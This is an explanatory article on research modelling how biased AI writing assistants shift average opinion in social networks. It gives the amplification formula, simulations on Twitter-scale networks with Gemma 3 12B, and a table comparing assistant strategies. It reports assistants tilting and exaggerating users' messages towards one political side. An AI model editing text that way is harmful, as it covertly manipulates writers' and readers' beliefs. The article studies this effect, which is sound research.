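The final shift is easy to derive if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, as when friends influence each other equally. Without AI, the average opinion would then stay at x̄₀. Let s be the shift once opinions have settled. The average message then differs from x̄₀ by ms + B, because the AI passes on a share m of the shift and adds its own bias. People give messages a weight of 1 − λ, so

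s = (1 − λ)(ms + B)

Solving for s gives the formula in the paper:

s = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.7/0.44 ≈ 1.59, so a one-off bias of 0.05 becomes a shift of about 0.08. The average moves from 0.45 to 0.53, from slightly favouring the death penalty to slightly favouring abolition. It has moved by 0.035 after one round and by 0.075, nearly the full shift, after five.

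The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If people gave their initial opinions a weight of 0.5, the same bias of 0.05 would produce a shift of only 0.042.

Under the formula, the multiplier can't exceed 1/(1 − m), however little weight people give their initial opinions. That limit is 5 in the example, and reaching it would bring the average exactly to ν. A high multiplier can also go with a small shift. If only a tenth of messages passed through the AI, the one-off bias would fall to 0.005 and the multiplier would rise to 2.2, but the final shift would be just 0.011.

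### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues then replaced the straight-line rule with curves estimated from edits Gemma 3 12B made to real texts. They ran the resulting model on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links.

The researchers used real links between users but made up the users' opinions, placing them at random in two clusters around 0.25 and 0.75. A fixed share of users passed every message through Gemma, and the rest never used it. The researchers ran each simulation 20 times, for 100 rounds each time.

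In one set of simulations, 40 percent of users started out in favour of abortion. Without AI, the average opinion stayed opposed, but it became more favourable as more users adopted Gemma, whose edits favoured abortion. Across topics, the average opinion tended to move further when the edits were more biased.

The largest amplification came from comparing 60 percent adoption with none. In the most extreme case, the long-run shift on abortion was about nine times the one-off bias. Shifts were larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and Gemma's bias was towards the smaller one.

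This figure is a maximum across many imagined populations, not an estimate for Twitter. In the straight-line version, a multiplier of nine is possible only if people give their initial opinions a weight of 0.1 or less. With the estimated curves, a large shift can also happen in other ways. Gemma and similar models often turned a mild post into a strong one, so a small push could move a nearly balanced network towards one side. That is probably why balance mattered so much, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

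### Assumptions that could change the result

The model includes only the AI's influence on readers. In the autocomplete experiments, however, writers' own beliefs moved towards the assistant's side, which would add to the shift.

In the model, people's initial opinions stay fixed and keep pulling them back toward where they started. If each new generation instead started at the average opinion where the previous one settled, the average in the worked example would rise from 0.45 to 0.53, then 0.58, then 0.62. Events such as a notorious murder or an exoneration could also easily outweigh the assistant's effect.

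It is also unrealistic to assume that people use the AI at a constant rate. In an additional simulation, Tsirtsis and colleagues made people less likely to use the AI as their opinions became stronger. The more sharply use declined, the further the average opinion moved towards the AI's side. This is surprising, since less use should mean less bias, and they do not explain it.

People differ in how much they use AI suggestions, as Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*. They had 711 Americans discuss political topics in small online groups, some with messages suggested by GPT-4o. When the suggestions reflected only the user's own stance, 45 percent of all messages came from the AI, though 18 percent of people never sent a suggested message. Heavier users of the suggestions also sent more messages. The model omits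 how much each person posts, so it could understate the influence of assistants whose heaviest users post the most.

Different assistants distort text in similar ways, so assuming that writers all share one assistant is less of a problem than it seems. In the British study by Röttger and colleagues, no two models significantly changed readers' impressions of writers in opposite directions on any measure.

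Readers might discount text they suspect came from an AI. If they gave every message half as much weight, the shift in the worked example would fall from 0.08 to about 0.02. But they would also pay less attention to one another's real opinions. To remove only the bias, readers would have to know which messages the AI had changed and in which direction.

The averaging rule is open to question. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a British experiment in which people discussed immigration over Zoom, and those in like-minded groups became more extreme. Averaging alone can't produce this, because an average never lies outside the range of the opinions being averaged.

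Nobody has tested the full model on a real platform. Experiments with people support Friedkin and Johnsen's original model, but the AI part has no such support. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, put people and AI agents into networks of 25 positions and had them revise statements about whether red meat causes disease. The mixed network was less polarised at the end than the all-human one, but the researchers ran each network only once. They also asked people what their group would agree with, not what they themselves believed, and the AI agents took part as members instead of editing people's messages.

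Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform, which would probably need the platform's cooperation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that courts would count biased editing as such a risk.

### What each strategy would do to a population

The paper doesn't compare the four strategies, but its model can be extended to do so by tracking the gap between the two sides as well as the average.

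A feature from Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, helps here. They divide a population into two groups and let η stand for how much of the difference between the groups survives in what each one hears. If people get 80 percent of their messages from their own group and 20 percent from the other, η is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Adding this to the straight-line model gives

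final gap = λ × initial gap / (1 − (1 − λ)ηm)

Suppose two groups of equal size start at 0.2 and 0.7, so the average is 0.45 and the gap is 0.5. With λ = 0.3 and η = 0.6, the model gives the results below. These are inferences from invented numbers, not findings from either paper.

| What the assistant does | Final average | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors faithfully, or there is no assistant | 0.45 | 0.26 |
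| Tilts every message, as in the worked example | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Mirrors, but puts each message 20 percent further from the midpoint | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Offers a balanced menu, and people choose carelessly a fifth of the time | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Abstains, and the letters that go unwritten lower the average message by 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Flags its tilt, and writers undo a fifth of it | 0.52 | 0.23 |
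| Competes with an assistant of the opposite slant, and people choose at random | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Competes with an assistant of the opposite slant, and each group chooses its own | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The gap shrinks from 0.5 in every row because people in the model move towards what they hear. The useful comparison is with 0.26, the gap without an assistant.

Faithful mirroring changes neither the gap between the two sides nor the average, since every message expresses its writer's real opinion. Exaggerated mirroring widens the gap. It also moves the average, because the population starts slightly in favour of the death penalty and exaggeration increases its distance from the midpoint. An assistant that exaggerates both sides equally could therefore help whichever side is already ahead.

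Michaud and Jansson conclude that rewriting what people send can widen the gap between groups only if people hear more from their own side. If everyone heard both groups equally, the final gap in the table would be 0.15 in every row. By contrast, an AI that adapts messages to each reader can drive groups apart even when both receive the same original messages.

Huq and colleagues ran the closest test of mirroring with people. They told GPT-4o to reinforce each user's stance "even if it is divisive", so the experiment tested forceful mirroring. People could change groups after each of four short rounds. Without AI, the average difference in opinion between groups grew by about 0.11 points per round on a seven-point scale, and the mirroring suggestions added another 0.18. The suggestions had no significant effect on the main measure of segregation, which was people's tendency to be in groups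 with others who shared their views.

Only 6.4 percent of participants ever changed their stance, so the groups moved apart mainly because people switched groups. The model can't capture this because its network is fixed. Suggestions that also acknowledged other members' views reduced segregation, but telling people to write that way had no detectable effect. A mirroring assistant might therefore divide people less if it kept the writer's position but answered the other side's points.

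When the menu is varied, careful choices work like faithful mirroring. Careless choices pull messages towards the menu's average. If the menu is balanced, that average is 0.5, and the effect is much like that of a coin-flipping assistant.

Even an assistant told to be neutral may have some effect. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions with language models playing the people. Consulting a neutral AI changed the average final rating by 0.07 points on a five-point scale in mixed groups and 0.12 in like-minded ones. These figures count the size of each change but not its direction, so random variation alone would put them above zero. The study also had the AI give its own view instead of drafting anyone's message, so it didn't test a drafting assistant directly.

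Abstaining moves the average in the table because abolitionists are more likely to give up on writing. This loss recurs every round, so a 0.02 drop in the average message becomes a shift of nearly 0.05.

Flagging does little in this example because writers leave most of the tilt in place. Undoing a fifth of it reduces the shift by only about 15 percent. If only the writer sees the flag, her readers also have no way to correct for the rest.

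Competing assistants resemble what Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity. The last two rows assume that one assistant pulls messages towards 0.05 and the other towards 0.85. Their biases cancel out in the average only if each has about half the users. If the abolitionist assistant had 70 percent of users, spread evenly across both groups, the average would rise to 0.50. If people instead chose the assistant that shared their politics, the average would stay at 0.45, but the gap would be wider than in any other row. Competition among today's assistants probably wouldn't cancel much of the bias, since they mostly lean the same way.
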